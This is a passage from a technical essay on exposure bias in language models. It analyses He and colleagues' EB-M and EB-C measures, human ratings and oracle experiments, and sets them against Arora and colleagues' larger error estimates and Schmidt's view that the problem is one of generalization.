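Backward BLEU is also the score most likely to reflect a difference in subject matter. In the two-word language, a model that always starts with A produces only A as its second word when it continues its own prefixes. Ordinary BLEU is perfect after either kind of prefix, since A occurs in real text. Backward BLEU is perfect after data prefixes but only 0.5 after model prefixes, because half of the real second words are B and the generated text contains none. The ratio of the two backward scores is 2, even though the model continues every prefix correctly.

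Something similar could happen in English. The longer a model writes, the further it can move from the subject of its prompt. If its passages then cover fewer subjects than Wikipedia does, its phrases will also be less varied. This loss of variety would be real, but it would be weak evidence for exposure bias because it would not show that the model continues its own prefixes badly.

### Checking with damaged prefixes

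A ratio near 1 means little if the score doesn't depend on the prefix. He et al. tested this by corrupting data prefixes. When they shuffled the words of the prefix, the model's BLEU score fell and the ratio rose to between 1.059 and 1.112. When they replaced a random 30 percent of the tokens with other words from the vocabulary, the performance loss was about 10 percent.

These controls show that the models respond to their prefixes and that BLEU can register the result. The ratio for shuffled prefixes also rises steadily with length, so the method can detect a growing effect. At 100 tokens, shuffling the prefix lowered the model's score by about 10 percent, while using its own text as the prefix lowered it by 0.3 percent. He and colleagues concluded that a model's own prefixes stay within its "comfort zone", close enough to real text for the model to continue them normally.

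In the controls, prefixes with their words in random order caused a loss of only 6 to 10 percent, even though they are useless as prose. A loss of 1 percent is therefore larger than it sounds, at about a tenth of the damage from scrambling everything. In the preprint, shuffled prefixes gave ratios from 1.020 to 1.066, and the lowest of these is no worse than some of the LSTM's ratios for its own, unshuffled text. The published figures separate the two conditions much more clearly, at least for BLEU.

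### Harm that begins within the continuation

Tianxing He and colleagues pointed out another weakness of the ratio. Even when the prefix comes from real data, the model generates the 20 scored tokens itself, so by the tenth token it is conditioning partly on its own output. Exposure bias can therefore lower both scores, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

How much this matters depends on how fast the harm appears. If it builds up slowly over 100 tokens, the 20 tokens after a data prefix will contain little of it, and the ratio will capture most of the harm. Harm that appears quickly and then stays constant is harder to detect. Suppose a model's quality drops by 10 percent once it has written five tokens, and the score is a simple average over tokens.

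| Continuation length | Score after data prefix | Score after model prefix | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.925 | 0.900 | 1.028 |
| 10 tokens | 0.950 | 0.900 | 1.056 |

After a data prefix, the first five tokens are unaffected and the other 15 lose 10 percent, so the average loss is 7.5 percent. After a model prefix, all 20 tokens lose 10 percent. Comparing the two would therefore show a loss of less than 3 percent when the real loss is 10 percent.

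With continuations of 10 tokens, however, the same harm would produce a ratio of 1.056. When He and colleagues ran that test, the ratio stayed at about 1.01 or less, which is evidence against a large harm that takes several tokens to appear. Neither length can rule out a harm that reaches its full size within one or two tokens. He and colleagues designed EB-C partly to address this problem, because predicting the next token after a data prefix involves none of the model's own words.

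### The human ratings

Automatic scores can agree poorly with human judgment, so He and colleagues also recruited 130 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate 20-token continuations from a transformer trained on all of WikiText-103. Each condition had 250 pairs of a context and a continuation, and five people rated each pair.

Raters first saw only the continuation and scored its quality (how grammatical, informative and logical it was) from 0 to 5. They then saw the prompt and prefix and scored consistency, or how well the continuation related to them, on the same scale. This order kept errors in the prefix from influencing the quality score. Each assignment mixed five continuations of data prefixes with five of model prefixes.

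The table gives the average ratings in pairs, with the rating after data prefixes first. The percentages are how much higher the first rating was than the second.

| Decoding | Prefix length | Quality (data / model) | Difference | Consistency (data / model) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancestral sampling | 20 | 3.74 / 3.72 | 0.5% | 3.43 / 3.31 | 3.8% |
| Ancestral sampling | 40 | 3.37 / 3.33 | 1.2% | 3.75 / 3.63 | 3.1% |
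| Ancestral sampling | 60 | 3.61 / 3.59 | 0.7% | 3.93 / 3.80 | 3.3% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 20 | 4.27 / 4.21 | 1.6% | 4.40 / 4.34 | 1.5% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 40 | 4.39 / 4.28 | 2.6% | 4.28 / 4.28 | 0.1% |
| Top-k (k = 40) | 60 | 4.51 / 4.42 | 2.0% | 4.55 / 4.53 | 0.4% |

With ancestral sampling, quality was about 1 percent higher and consistency about 3 percent higher after data prefixes. Neither difference grew with prefix length, although the longest prefix tested was only 60 tokens.

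Averaged over the three lengths, the quality difference is 0.8 percent, with a standard error of about 0.6 if the groups of ratings were independent. The ratings are compatible with no harm or with a loss of about 2 percent, but not with a loss of 10 percent. The 3 percent difference in consistency is probably real, because it is several times its standard error.

The cause of the 3 percent difference is less certain. He et al. called the consistency comparison a little "unfair" because the prefix affects the rating. If the prefix is confused, even a good continuation will seem less related to it. The 3 percent therefore includes the effect of faults already in the prefix as well as any harm to the continuation, though both matter to someone reading the whole passage.

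With top-k sampling, the consistency difference shrank to between 0.1 and 1.5 percent, which He and colleagues suspected was because the prefixes were cleaner. If so, we would expect the quality difference to shrink too, but it rose to about 2 percent. The rise may be due to chance, since the two averages are only about one and a half standard errors apart. Even so, the ratings are not evidence that top-k sampling hides a loss of quality.

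The decoding method affected quality ratings much more than the prefix did. Top-k sampling raised the ratings by between 0.5 and 1 point, while replacing model prefixes with data prefixes raised them by 0.02 to 0.11. The ratings with and without top-k sampling came from separate rounds, so that comparison is rougher, but the gain from top-k was still far larger than the gain from removing every error in the prefixes.

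### What a ratio near 1 leaves open

Tianxing He and colleagues wrote that their measures are only reasonable proxies, since nobody had defined the original claim rigorously. They also warned that the measures do not assess a model's overall quality. A unigram model, which draws each word independently, has an EB-M of 1, meaning no measured exposure bias, because its continuations are equally bad after any prefix.

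The example applies in a weaker form to real models. A model that makes little use of earlier text loses little when that text is bad, so a low ratio can reflect poor use of context as well as resistance to errors. The losses from shuffled prefixes show that the transformer used its context to some extent, but they don't show that errors would do as little harm to a model that relies on context more heavily.

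In the 2019 version of their paper, He and colleagues called exposure bias "only a minor problem" for models trained by maximum likelihood. In the 2021 version, they limited the finding to open-ended writing, the setting they had tested, and allowed that the harm could be more serious in other tasks. They also wrote that their results should not discourage work on other training methods.

They cautioned against applying the same procedure to tasks where each input has a single reference answer. Suppose a dialogue system is asked, "Hey, what did you do yesterday?" and the reference answer is "I watched a movie." Given the data prefix "I watched", the system can easily guess "a movie" and match both remaining words. Without that prefix, it might answer "I went to school", which is just as good a reply, but "to school" matches neither word. Data prefixes would then appear to improve the output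 enormously because they reveal part of the reference answer. A fair test would need a new reference for each prefix the model wrote, in this case a human continuation of "I went".

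## The word-level test

Corpus BLEU scores 10,000 continuations as one pool, so randomly shuffling them among the prefixes would not change the score. EB-M therefore cannot detect one kind of harm that exposure bias might cause, in which a model keeps writing fluently but loses track of its own text.

In the earlier two-letter language, the texts "A A" and "B B" are equally common. Given prefixes from the data, a model that always picks the wrong second letter would still produce A half the time and B half the time, as in real text. A score that pools the second letters across prefixes would therefore be perfect, even though every continuation is wrong.

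### From a passage to one next word

He and colleagues designed a second measure, EB-C, in which the C stands for "conditional". It compares the model's distribution for a single next word with the true distribution after the same prefix. The average distance between the two is the conditional generation deviation, or CGD:

CGD(H, l) = average of d(P(· | C, W), Q(· | C, W))

P is the true distribution, Q is the model's, and d is a distance such as total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence. The average runs over prompts C from real text, each followed by a prefix W of l tokens. H gives the origin of the prefix, which is D for data and M for the model. Dividing one average by the other gives the measure:

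EB-C(l) = CGD(M, l) / CGD(D, l)

CGD measures error, so EB-C has model prefixes in the numerator, whereas EB-M has them in the denominator. For both ratios, a value above 1 means harm. An EB-C of 1.05 means that the model's next-word predictions are 5 percent further from the truth after its own text than after real text.

In the two-letter language, total variation is 1 after either letter, so CGD exposes the model that always picks wrongly. It also clears the model that He and colleagues' measure of 2019 had condemned, which always starts with A but repeats the first letter correctly. That model has a CGD of 0 after both kinds of prefix. (The ratio is then 0/0, but there is no error left to compare.)

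Scoring a single word also means that harm from model prefixes affects only the numerator, whereas in EB-M it could lower both scores.

However, EB-C tests only whether a model continues its own text properly, not whether the finished passage is good, because it does not count mistakes already in the prefix. Once the transformer had moved the Slayer song to an invented 2004 album, a 2005 release date was a sensible continuation, so EB-C would not treat predicting it as an error.

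### Why the true distribution must be known

Computing total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence requires the true probability of every word in the vocabulary. In real text, a particular run of 40 tokens almost never occurs twice, so we see only one next word for each prefix. That is enough to compute perplexity, which depends only on the probability the model gave to that word. But if the model gave "left" a probability of 0.5 and "left" came next, we still don't know whether 0.5 was too high or too low.

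Model prefixes are worse because they have no real next word. For example, if a model begins an article about an album that doesn't exist, nobody has written the rest of it.

He and colleagues got around this by using a language model as the oracle. It was a 16-layer Transformer-XL, a transformer that carries information over from earlier stretches of text, trained on all of WikiText-103. They treated its distribution as the true one and sampled a training set from it about as large as the original, which has 101 million words. They then trained a 4-layer Transformer-XL on this text, starting from random parameters. The oracle can give its full next-word distribution after any prefix, including one that the smaller model wrote, so they could calculate both CGDs directly. They used 10,000 samples from each model, with prompts of 20 tokens as before.

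The smaller model was a poor copy of the oracle. Its perplexity on the real test text was 84, against 24 for the oracle, so the oracle gave the real next word 3.5 times as much probability on average (geometric mean). Some of that gap may come from training the smaller model on the oracle's writing instead of people's, but its predictions were also far from the oracle's. The total variation distance was about 0.3, so 30 percent of the probability would have to move to other words to make the two predictions agree. Such a model should write prefixes with many errors.

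The ground truth is known in this set-up because He and colleagues defined it. But the language is artificial. It comes from an oracle, a transformer of the same design as the smaller model that learns from it, and is probably easier for that model to imitate than human writing. The oracle may also continue a muddled prefix much as the smaller model does, whereas a person would try to repair the muddle or give up.

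### The ratio at each length

The table gives EB-C for prefixes of 20 to 100 tokens. For the last row, He et al. shuffled the words of the data prefix.

| Distance | 20 tokens | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 1.005 | 1.010 | 1.001 | 1.002 | 1.002 | 1.000 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1.019 | 1.027 | 1.013 | 1.013 | 1.011 | 1.009 |
| Jensen–Shannon, shuffled prefix | 1.885 | 1.886 | 1.869 | 1.869 | 1.886 | 1.926 |

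The model's own prefixes raised its error by at most 1 percent on total variation and by 1 to 3 percent on Jensen–Shannon divergence. The ratios varied by about 0.01 between runs. Each reported ratio is an average of ten runs, so its uncertainty is 0.003 or 0.004 if the runs were independent. If so, the Jensen–Shannon ratios at short lengths exceed 1 by more than chance would explain, but most of the total variation ratios do not.

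Neither row rises with length. The Jensen–Shannon ratio is highest at 30 tokens and lowest at 100, the opposite of what we would expect if errors built up.

The two distances give different figures partly because, for small errors, Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference between two distributions, while total variation grows in proportion to it. If two words each have a true probability of 0.5, a model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has a total variation of 0.2 and a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.021. At 0.9 and 0.1, total variation doubles to 0.4, but Jensen–Shannon divergence is about five times as large, at 0.102. If every difference grew by 1 percent, total variation would rise by 1 percent and Jensen–Shannon divergence by about 2 percent, so the two rows of the table may well describe the same small effect.

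The distances themselves are more informative than the ratios in some ways:

| Prefix | Jensen–Shannon, 20 tokens | Jensen–Shannon, 60 tokens | Total variation, 20 tokens | Total variation, 60 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 0.102 | 0.109 | 0.293 | 0.312 |
| Model | 0.104 | 0.111 | 0.294 | 0.313 |
| Shuffled data | 0.194 | 0.207 | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The model's error after its own text rises from 0.104 to 0.111 as the prefix grows from 20 to 60 tokens, an increase of nearly 7 percent. The error after data prefixes rises by the same proportion, so the increase alone doesn't show that errors accumulate. Predictions get harder for the smaller model later in a passage, regardless of who wrote it, perhaps because a 4-layer model can't use a long context as well as the oracle can. Separating this effect from exposure bias requires comparing the two errors at equal prefix length.

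Shuffling the prefix shows how much the measure can change. It added 0.092 to the Jensen–Shannon divergence at 20 tokens, while the model's own text added 0.002, about a fiftieth as much. Shuffling lowered the model's passage-level scores by only 6 to 10 percent, so a 1 percent loss there was harder to dismiss. The word-level test scores the word immediately after the damaged prefix, rather than one somewhere in the next 20 tokens. He et al. suspected that the word-level figures for damaged prefixes are larger because the model has no chance to recover first.

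The ratio doesn't show how a better model would do. An extra error of 0.002 is 2 percent of 0.102, but it would be 10 percent of 0.02, so a strong model could have a much higher EB-C than this weak one with the same added error. A strong model would presumably also write cleaner prefixes and so add less error. Finding out which effect matters more would take experiments on more than a single 4-layer model.

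In an earlier preprint of this work, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported the same pattern. Most ratios were about 1.01 or 1.02 and did not increase with longer prefixes. But the published results stop at 100 tokens, so they cannot rule out slow growth that would matter only in much longer texts.

### A model with a large EB-C

Although these ratios are close to 1, EB-C can be large, as He and colleagues showed with an example they built by hand. Texts are again two letters long, but the source now produces AA, AB, BA and BB equally often, so each letter has a probability of 0.5 at both steps. The model starts with A 90 percent of the time. After A, it gives another A a probability of 0.9, and after B, it correctly gives each letter a probability of 0.5.

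| First letter | Model's error on the second letter (total variation) | Share of data prefixes | Share of model prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The CGD is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.2 on data prefixes and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.36 on model prefixes. The EB-C is therefore 0.36 / 0.2 = 1.8.

All of the model's second-letter error comes after A, so the ratio is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8 for any distance measure. EB-C is high only when a model overproduces the prefixes it continues badly. If a model instead overproduces the prefixes it continues well, EB-C is below 1, and He and colleagues measured values below 1 for one adversarially trained model.

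They then argued that maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) is unlikely to produce the model in the example. If the model predicts better after B than after A, it has probably seen more training texts that start with B. But MLE would then have taught it to start with B more often, not less. They concluded that exposure bias "seems to be conflicting with the MLE principle".

For a model that can learn each of the three probabilities separately, this argument is good. Maximum likelihood then sets each probability to the frequency in the training set. Suppose that by chance 60 of 100 training texts start with A and 40 with B. The model will start with A too often, but it has had more practice in what follows A. Its estimates of a 50–50 split will typically be off by about 0.052 after A and 0.063 after B, so we would expect

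EB-C ≈ (0.6 × 0.052 + 0.4 × 0.063) / (0.5 × 0.052 + 0.5 × 0.063) ≈ 0.98

The model does slightly better on its own prefixes than on real ones. Such a model could have exactly the probabilities in the example if its 100 training texts were 81 AA, 9 AB, 5 BA and 5 BB. But the chance that a source with four equally likely texts would produce that set is less than one in 10³⁰.

The argument fails when the model cannot learn each probability separately. For example, a model might be unable to tell the start of a text from the position after an A, so it must use the same probability θ of writing A in both places. It can still learn the prediction after B independently. Suppose the source starts with either letter equally often, always follows A with A, and follows B with either letter equally often. In 100 texts, the model uses θ for 150 predictions, 100 at the start and 50 after an A. The correct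 letter is A in 50 of the predictions at the start and all 50 after an A, so maximum likelihood sets θ to 100/150, or 2/3.

The model now starts with A two-thirds of the time instead of half. After A its error is 1/3, because it should give another A a probability of 1, and after B it has no error. The CGD is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 on data prefixes and 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9 on model prefixes, so EB-C is 4/3, or about 1.33. More data will not help, because the proportions stay the same.

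If the source instead always follows A with B, the same calculation gives θ = 1/3. The error after A is still 1/3, but the model now writes A too rarely, and EB-C falls to 0.67. A limited model trained by maximum likelihood can therefore have a high or low EB-C, depending on how its limits fit the source.

This is a case of misspecification, in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) describe the same divide in general theory in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. If the set of available models contains the true distribution, maximum likelihood with enough data brings the distribution of whole generated texts close to it. If it does not, maximum likelihood can choose a bad model even though a good one is available. They suggest that language models may well be in this second situation,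 since a model of limited capacity has to represent all the text on the internet.

He and colleagues were therefore right that training is unlikely to produce their own example, but wrong to suggest that exposure bias and maximum likelihood conflict in general. Their 4-layer model was probably misspecified too, since it was much smaller than its oracle, yet its ratio was still only 1.01 to 1.03. That measurement is better evidence for a small effect than the argument from principle.

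## Why the measurements disagree

Arora et al. generated text from GPT-2 with ancestral sampling and found 39 percent more error on that text than the model's error on real text would predict. He et al. used the same decoding method and found an effect of only 1 or 2 percent. Both results can be correct, because the two teams used different models, oracles, distance measures and passage lengths.

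Excess accumulated error and EB-C both compare a model's error after its own text with its error after real text. On the EB-C scale, where 1 means no harm, an excess error of 39 percent becomes 1.39, compared with the 1.00 to 1.03 that He and colleagues reported. The table lists the differences in method and how each probably affects the gap.

| | Arora and colleagues | He and colleagues, EB-C | Effect on the gap |
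|---|---|---|---|
| Error counted | Sum over the passage | One word after the prefix | Narrows it |
| Length | Up to 512 tokens | 20 to 100 tokens | Widens it |
| Distance | KL divergence, with no upper limit | Total variation and Jensen–Shannon, both bounded | Probably widens it |
| Oracle's training | Extra training on Wikipedia, which the judged model lacked | The judged model learned from the oracle's own text | Probably widens it |
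| Oracle's judgment of odd text | Uncertain | Uncertain | Could go either way |

### Comparing the two at the same length

Excess accumulated error includes the early tokens of a passage, so it understates the harm near its end. By contrast, EB-C at 100 tokens measures only the next word.

Length has the opposite effect and matters more. Suppose GPT-2's excess rose in a straight line to 39 percent at 500 tokens, which is roughly what Arora and colleagues reported. If the excess up to length l is a × l and the error on real text is a constant ε, the total error is lε(1 + al). The error at position l is the slope of that total, ε(1 + 2al), so the excess at one position is twice the average excess up to that point. This lets us put both results on the same footing:

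| Position | Excess implied for GPT-2 | Excess in EB-C, Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | about 3% | 1.9% |
| 60 tokens | about 9% | 1.1% |
| 100 tokens | about 16% | 0.9% |

The two studies' results are nearly the same at 20 tokens. After that, GPT-2's excess keeps growing while the ratio in the other experiment does not, so the results differ mostly in whether the harm builds up. Longer passages alone cannot explain this difference, because the two trends have already separated by 100 tokens. Kim and colleagues also identified the first 50 tokens of their students' responses as the part where errors tend to accumulate.

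### A few bad prefixes can dominate KL divergence

An average error can rise because the model does slightly worse after every prefix or much worse after a few, and KL divergence is far more sensitive to the few large errors. Suppose 1 percent of a model's prefixes go badly wrong and the other 99 percent are as easy to continue as real text. The values below are invented but consistent with one another.

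| Distance | Ordinary prefix | Derailed prefix | Average with 1% derailed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0995 | 99% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0125 | 0.60 | 0.0184 | 47% |
| Total variation | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.158 | 5% |

For the same text from the same model, the measured excess is 99 percent with KL divergence and 5 percent with total variation. Both figures are correct. Total variation gives a low figure because most predictions are unaffected, and KL divergence gives a high one because a few are very bad. Those few matter a good deal to anyone who reads a passage containing them.

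This probably doesn't account for the whole disagreement. In He and colleagues' experiment, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence was about 0.10 after real text and between 0.001 and 0.003 higher after model-generated prefixes. If the divergence after a derailed prefix is 0.60, which is 0.50 above the average for real text, then between 0.2 and 0.6 percent of the prefixes would have to be derailed to produce that increase. For small errors, KL divergence is about four times Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the ordinary KL divergence would be near 0.4. If it rises to 5 after derailed prefixes, the average would increase by between 2 and 7 percent.

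On these assumptions, switching to KL divergence would have doubled or tripled the measured effect but still left it far below 39 percent. The estimate is rough, because KL divergence can also rise on prefixes where Jensen–Shannon divergence is already near its limit. Still, if derailed prefixes had become more common as passages lengthened, the Jensen–Shannon ratio should have risen too, but it fell.

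### What the oracle expects

The oracles also differ. Arora and colleagues gave their oracle extra training on Wikipedia that GPT-2 lacked, so GPT-2's measured error could grow simply because its text drifted toward ordinary web prose.

Suppose GPT-2's error is 0.20 after encyclopedia-style text and 0.40 after blog-style text, where the oracle still predicts an encyclopedia style. If 39 percent of GPT-2's passages have drifted into blog style, the average error is 0.61 × 0.20 + 0.39 × 0.40 = 0.278. That is 39 percent above 0.20, although no passage is badly written and no mistake has led to another. The excess would also grow with length as more passages drifted.

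Even a real drift away from Wikipedia in GPT-2's text would be poor evidence about teacher forcing, because the prefixes in its training data came mostly from web pages. The model's own text may be closer to those pages than a Wikipedia article is.

The choice of prompts has the opposite effect. The prompts came from the training portion of WikiText-103, which the oracle had presumably seen. An oracle that has partly memorized an article will predict its next words with unusual confidence, which increases GPT-2's measured error on real text and so reduces the excess.

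In He and colleagues' experiment, the oracle generated the smaller model's training text, so the two models had no such difference in style. That makes the experiment a cleaner test of the effect of prefixes.

The distillation studies help separate these explanations because they combine KL divergence with an oracle that the student has learned to imitate. Conventionally trained students still had a large excess, which leveled off at about 30 percent in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A large excess can therefore occur without a mismatch like the one between GPT-2 and its oracle. These studies can't show how much of the excess comes from the choice of distance, because they did not report the same comparison with total variation.

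### Can an oracle judge text it would never write?

Any oracle that is itself a language model may have trouble with passages unlike its training data. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this "reversed exposure bias" in *Backtracking When It Strays*. They compared two large teacher models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, with a student of about 4 billion parameters on long chains of reasoning.

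Wang and colleagues reported that the teacher gave the tokens in student-written text lower probabilities than the student did. They also compared the teacher's predictions after its own text with its predictions after the student's text, and found that the KL divergence between the two grew with length. They concluded that the teacher struggles to give useful guidance on flawed reasoning.

Their conclusion may be right, but we would expect both results even from a reliable teacher. On average, a model gives its own samples a higher log probability than any other model does. Suppose a student writes "heads" 70 percent of the time and "tails" otherwise, while a teacher gives each side a probability of 50 percent. On the student's text, the average log probability is −0.61 under the student and −0.69 under the teacher, even if the coin is fair and the teacher's prediction is therefore perfect.

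The growing divergence has an equally ordinary explanation. Two solutions to the same problem may begin alike and then take different routes, so by the 500th token their next words have little to do with each other, and even a perfect model would make different predictions for them. To show that the teacher had become unreliable, Wang and colleagues would need an independent standard for what should come next in the student's text.

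Without that standard, we can't tell whether an unreliable oracle raises or lowers the model's measured error. The error will be too high if the oracle's predictions after a garbled passage are idiosyncratic. It will be too low if the oracle and the model have both learned to repeat a sentence that has already appeared twice, because their predictions will then match almost perfectly on terrible text.

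### People as the oracle, and a large baseline

In a preprint, He and colleagues avoided the problem by asking workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick the most likely next word after a prefix, which came from either Wikipedia or a transformer. The workers chose from the model's five most probable words, shown in random order, or answered that none was plausible. The error was the share of answers that differed from the model's most probable word.

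| Prefix length | Disagreement after data prefixes | Disagreement after model prefixes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 72.6% | 73.8% | 1.016 |
| 20 tokens | 73.5% | 75.2% | 1.022 |
| 30 tokens | 73.1% | 75.2% | 1.029 |

The ratios match those from the model oracle, and He and colleagues took this match as support for a small effect. The ratios rise with length, but by no more than they vary between repeated evaluations.

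This test could hardly have found a large effect, however. Disagreement cannot exceed 100 percent, so when it starts at 73 percent the ratio can never pass 1.37. An excess of 39 percent was mathematically impossible. Even people who picked one of the five words at random would disagree with the model only 80 percent of the time. At 30 tokens, model prefixes raised disagreement by 2.1 points, which is about 30 percent of the distance from 73.1 percent to that random level. (Because people could reject all five words, 80 percent is a reference point and not a limit.)

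An absolute gap looks small as a ratio whenever the denominator is large. But in the word-level test with the model oracle, the denominator was only about 0.29 on total variation, so EB-C could have risen to about 3.4, enough to show a large effect.

Researchers should publish the errors themselves alongside the ratio, as He and colleagues did. Their figures rule out a gap that is large in either absolute or percentage terms, at least for that model and prefixes of up to 60 tokens.

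### How much damage can corpus BLEU detect?

BLEU is also hard to interpret, because even shuffling the prefixes lowered it by only 2 to 11 percent across the April 2020 preprint and the published paper. A 1 percent loss could therefore be trivial, or it could be half of the largest loss the score can register.

We can find out which by dividing the loss from model prefixes by the loss from shuffled prefixes of the same length. He and colleagues did not calculate this ratio, but we can derive it from the ratios they reported.

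| Version | Prefix length | Loss from model prefixes | Loss from shuffled prefixes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | 5 tokens | 0.9% | 2.0% | about 45% |
| Preprint | 30 tokens | 1.3% | 6.6% | about 20% |
| Published paper | 60 tokens | 0.1% | 10.2% | about 1% |
| Published paper | 100 tokens | 0.3% | 11.2% | about 3% |

The preprint's "only 1 percent" was much weaker evidence than it looked, because after five tokens the model's own text did nearly half as much damage as scrambled text. Scrambling did little damage partly because a five-word prefix contains little to scramble and the model has 20 more words in which to recover. The missing prompt probably also inflated the loss from model prefixes.

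The published figures do not have this weakness. With a shared prompt and longer prefixes, the loss was close to zero by the score's own standard, and chance variation between runs could change the shares by only one or two percentage points. The word-level test supports the same conclusion, with a share of about 1 percent at 100 tokens on Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The control ratios changed between drafts. For shuffled prefixes of 20 to 60 tokens, He and colleagues reported ratios of 1.106 to 1.135 in another draft and 1.059 to 1.102 in the published paper, although the ratios for model prefixes were identical. The shares are approximate, but the loss from model prefixes looks small against either set of controls. An insensitive score can explain why the early evidence was weak, but not why the final effect was so small.

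### Is this just ordinary generalization?

A third view is that exposure bias is a special name for a common problem. Every trained model does worse on material it hasn't seen, and a model's own text is one kind of unseen material. Schmidt (2019) argued in *Generalization in Generation* that exposure bias is "a lack of generalization", with generalization judged by some standard other than likelihood.

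The argument starts from the chain rule, which makes a sentence's likelihood the product of each word's probability given the real words before it. Maximizing that likelihood therefore requires training on prefixes from the data. A model with enough capacity can match its training text perfectly this way, so any problem must involve sentences outside the training set.

Likelihood is a poor guide to the quality of sentences outside the test set. Suppose a model gives equal probability to a sensible new sentence and to "I don't know. I don't know. I don't know." If neither is in the test set, both lower the model's test score equally, though a reader would object only to the second. Schmidt thinks that people who complain of exposure bias are applying this reader's standard without stating it, and that the proposed remedies, when they work, do so through regularization, which keeps a model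 from fitting its training data too closely.

Schmidt tested several of them on a million sentences from a collection of books, using a small recurrent network. The table gives the average loss per sentence for three versions. Scheduled sampling here replaced about 1 percent of the real words in the prefixes with the model's own. Schmidt's method drew words from a mix of the model's predictions and words similar in meaning to the correct one.

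| Training method | Loss on training sentences | Loss on new sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 47.65 | 53.01 | 5.36 |
| Scheduled sampling | 48.08 | 52.90 | 4.82 |
| Schmidt's method | 48.06 | 52.87 | 4.81 |

Both alternatives fit the training sentences worse and the new sentences slightly better, as would be expected from regularization. They also improved predictions after real prefixes, where exposure bias cannot cause the errors. This supports Schmidt's reading, but the gain on new sentences was under 0.3 percent, and the experiment did not test whether the generated text improved.

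Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Exposure Bias in Adversarial Language Modeling*, measured the link between exposure bias and unseen text. They gave a small LSTM the openings of news sentences from its training set and from a test set, sampled completions at a temperature of 0.5, and scored them with BLEU. Scores fell as the openings got longer, and fell faster for the unseen ones. The researchers took this as proof that exposure bias exists.

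Xu and colleagues compared how well models completed openings from the training data and openings they had not seen. Tianxing He and colleagues replied that this measures the generalization gap, and they were right, because people wrote both sets of openings. Xu and colleagues also scored each completion against the set its opening came from, which rewards a model for reciting training sentences. Their own results fit the reply too. Scheduled sampling gives a model practice with its own words, but models trained that way and models trained with teacher forcing both scored sharply lower on long unseen openings.

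The only reply He and colleagues made to Schmidt was that Schmidt's discussion was valuable but offered no way to measure the problem. Arora and colleagues made a similar complaint. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't refute the idea. A small example shows why the three positions can be compatible. Suppose a model's error is 0.10 after prefixes it trained on, 0.20 after new real prefixes, and 0.21 after prefixes it generated itself.

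- The comparison of seen and unseen text finds that error doubles.
- EB-C finds a harm of 5 percent, provided its data prefixes are new to the model.

Ordinary generalization is then by far the larger problem, and it nearly cancels out of EB-C because it affects both sides of the ratio. A value near 1 means that a model's own text is no harder to continue than other unfamiliar text, though the model may handle both poorly.

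### An experiment that could settle the difference

No one appears to have directly replicated either study on a language model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest work, Chen and colleagues calculated excess error, but not EB-C, for models that describe images. Dhakal and colleagues also calculated excess error, for student models from the older GPT-2 and Llama families. Wang and colleagues used recent models but compared predictions across different texts, which measures neither excess error nor EB-C.

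The missing experiment would apply both measures to one model, with one oracle and one decoding method:

1. Choose a strong open model as the oracle and sample a large training corpus from it.
2. Train smaller models of several sizes on that corpus by teacher forcing, so that at least one comes close to the oracle.
3. Give each model and the oracle the same new prompts, and let both write at least 512 tokens by ancestral sampling.
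4. At every position, record the KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation distances between the model and the oracle, after the model's text and after the oracle's.
5. Repeat the measurement with an oracle that has had extra training on Wikipedia, leaving the smaller models unchanged.

The fourth step takes almost no extra work, since all three distances are computed from the same pair of predictions. Researchers should publish the spread of errors across passages as well as the average, to show whether a few derailed passages account for most of the KL divergence.

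Each explanation implies a different result. If KL divergence rises by tens of percent while total variation barely changes, the two teams measured the same behavior with different distances. If all three distances stay nearly flat until the oracle gets its extra training, much of GPT-2's 39 percent came from a mismatch with Wikipedia. If all three rise steadily after the first 100 tokens, He and colleagues stopped measuring too soon.

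## Whether models recover from their own mistakes or add to them

According to the original claim about exposure bias, one bad word leads to another and the damage builds up. He and colleagues proposed that models instead tend to return to normal text after a mistake, which they called self-recovery. This would explain why they measured so little harm. Researchers can test both ideas by damaging the text a model has to continue and examining what it writes next.

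### Four kinds of prefix

He and colleagues gave their transformer four kinds of prefix: real text, the model's own text, real text with the words in random order, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary. If errors lead to more errors, the last two should produce gibberish. One shuffled prefix, from an article about Hurricane Beatriz, ended with "hurricane from ) to the The killed". The model continued with "or injured doctor and his loved ones", then wrote a sentence about a character named Razzi, "the first modern hurricane on record".

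The model's text mostly became grammatical again within a few words, but it still didn't make sense. Even after a prefix of random words, the model produced recognizable sentences.

A small test of German-to-English translation gave a similar result. The researchers forced the first three words of the English output and let the model finish. For "ich fuhr also zum gericht", it normally wrote "so i went to the court". After the random start "ge bor last", it continued with "year , i went to court". After a start taken from an unrelated sentence, it wrote "the reasons for me to go to the court", which is grammatical and on the right subject but not a correct translation. Recovery should be easier here than in open-ended writing, because the model still has the German sentence however bad the English becomes.

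### Letting the model write on

To measure recovery, He and colleagues left a gap between the damage and the text they scored. They damaged a prefix, let the model write some tokens after it, and scored only what came next. They then compared that score with the score after real text of the same total length:

Ratio = score after real text / score after damaged text followed by the gap

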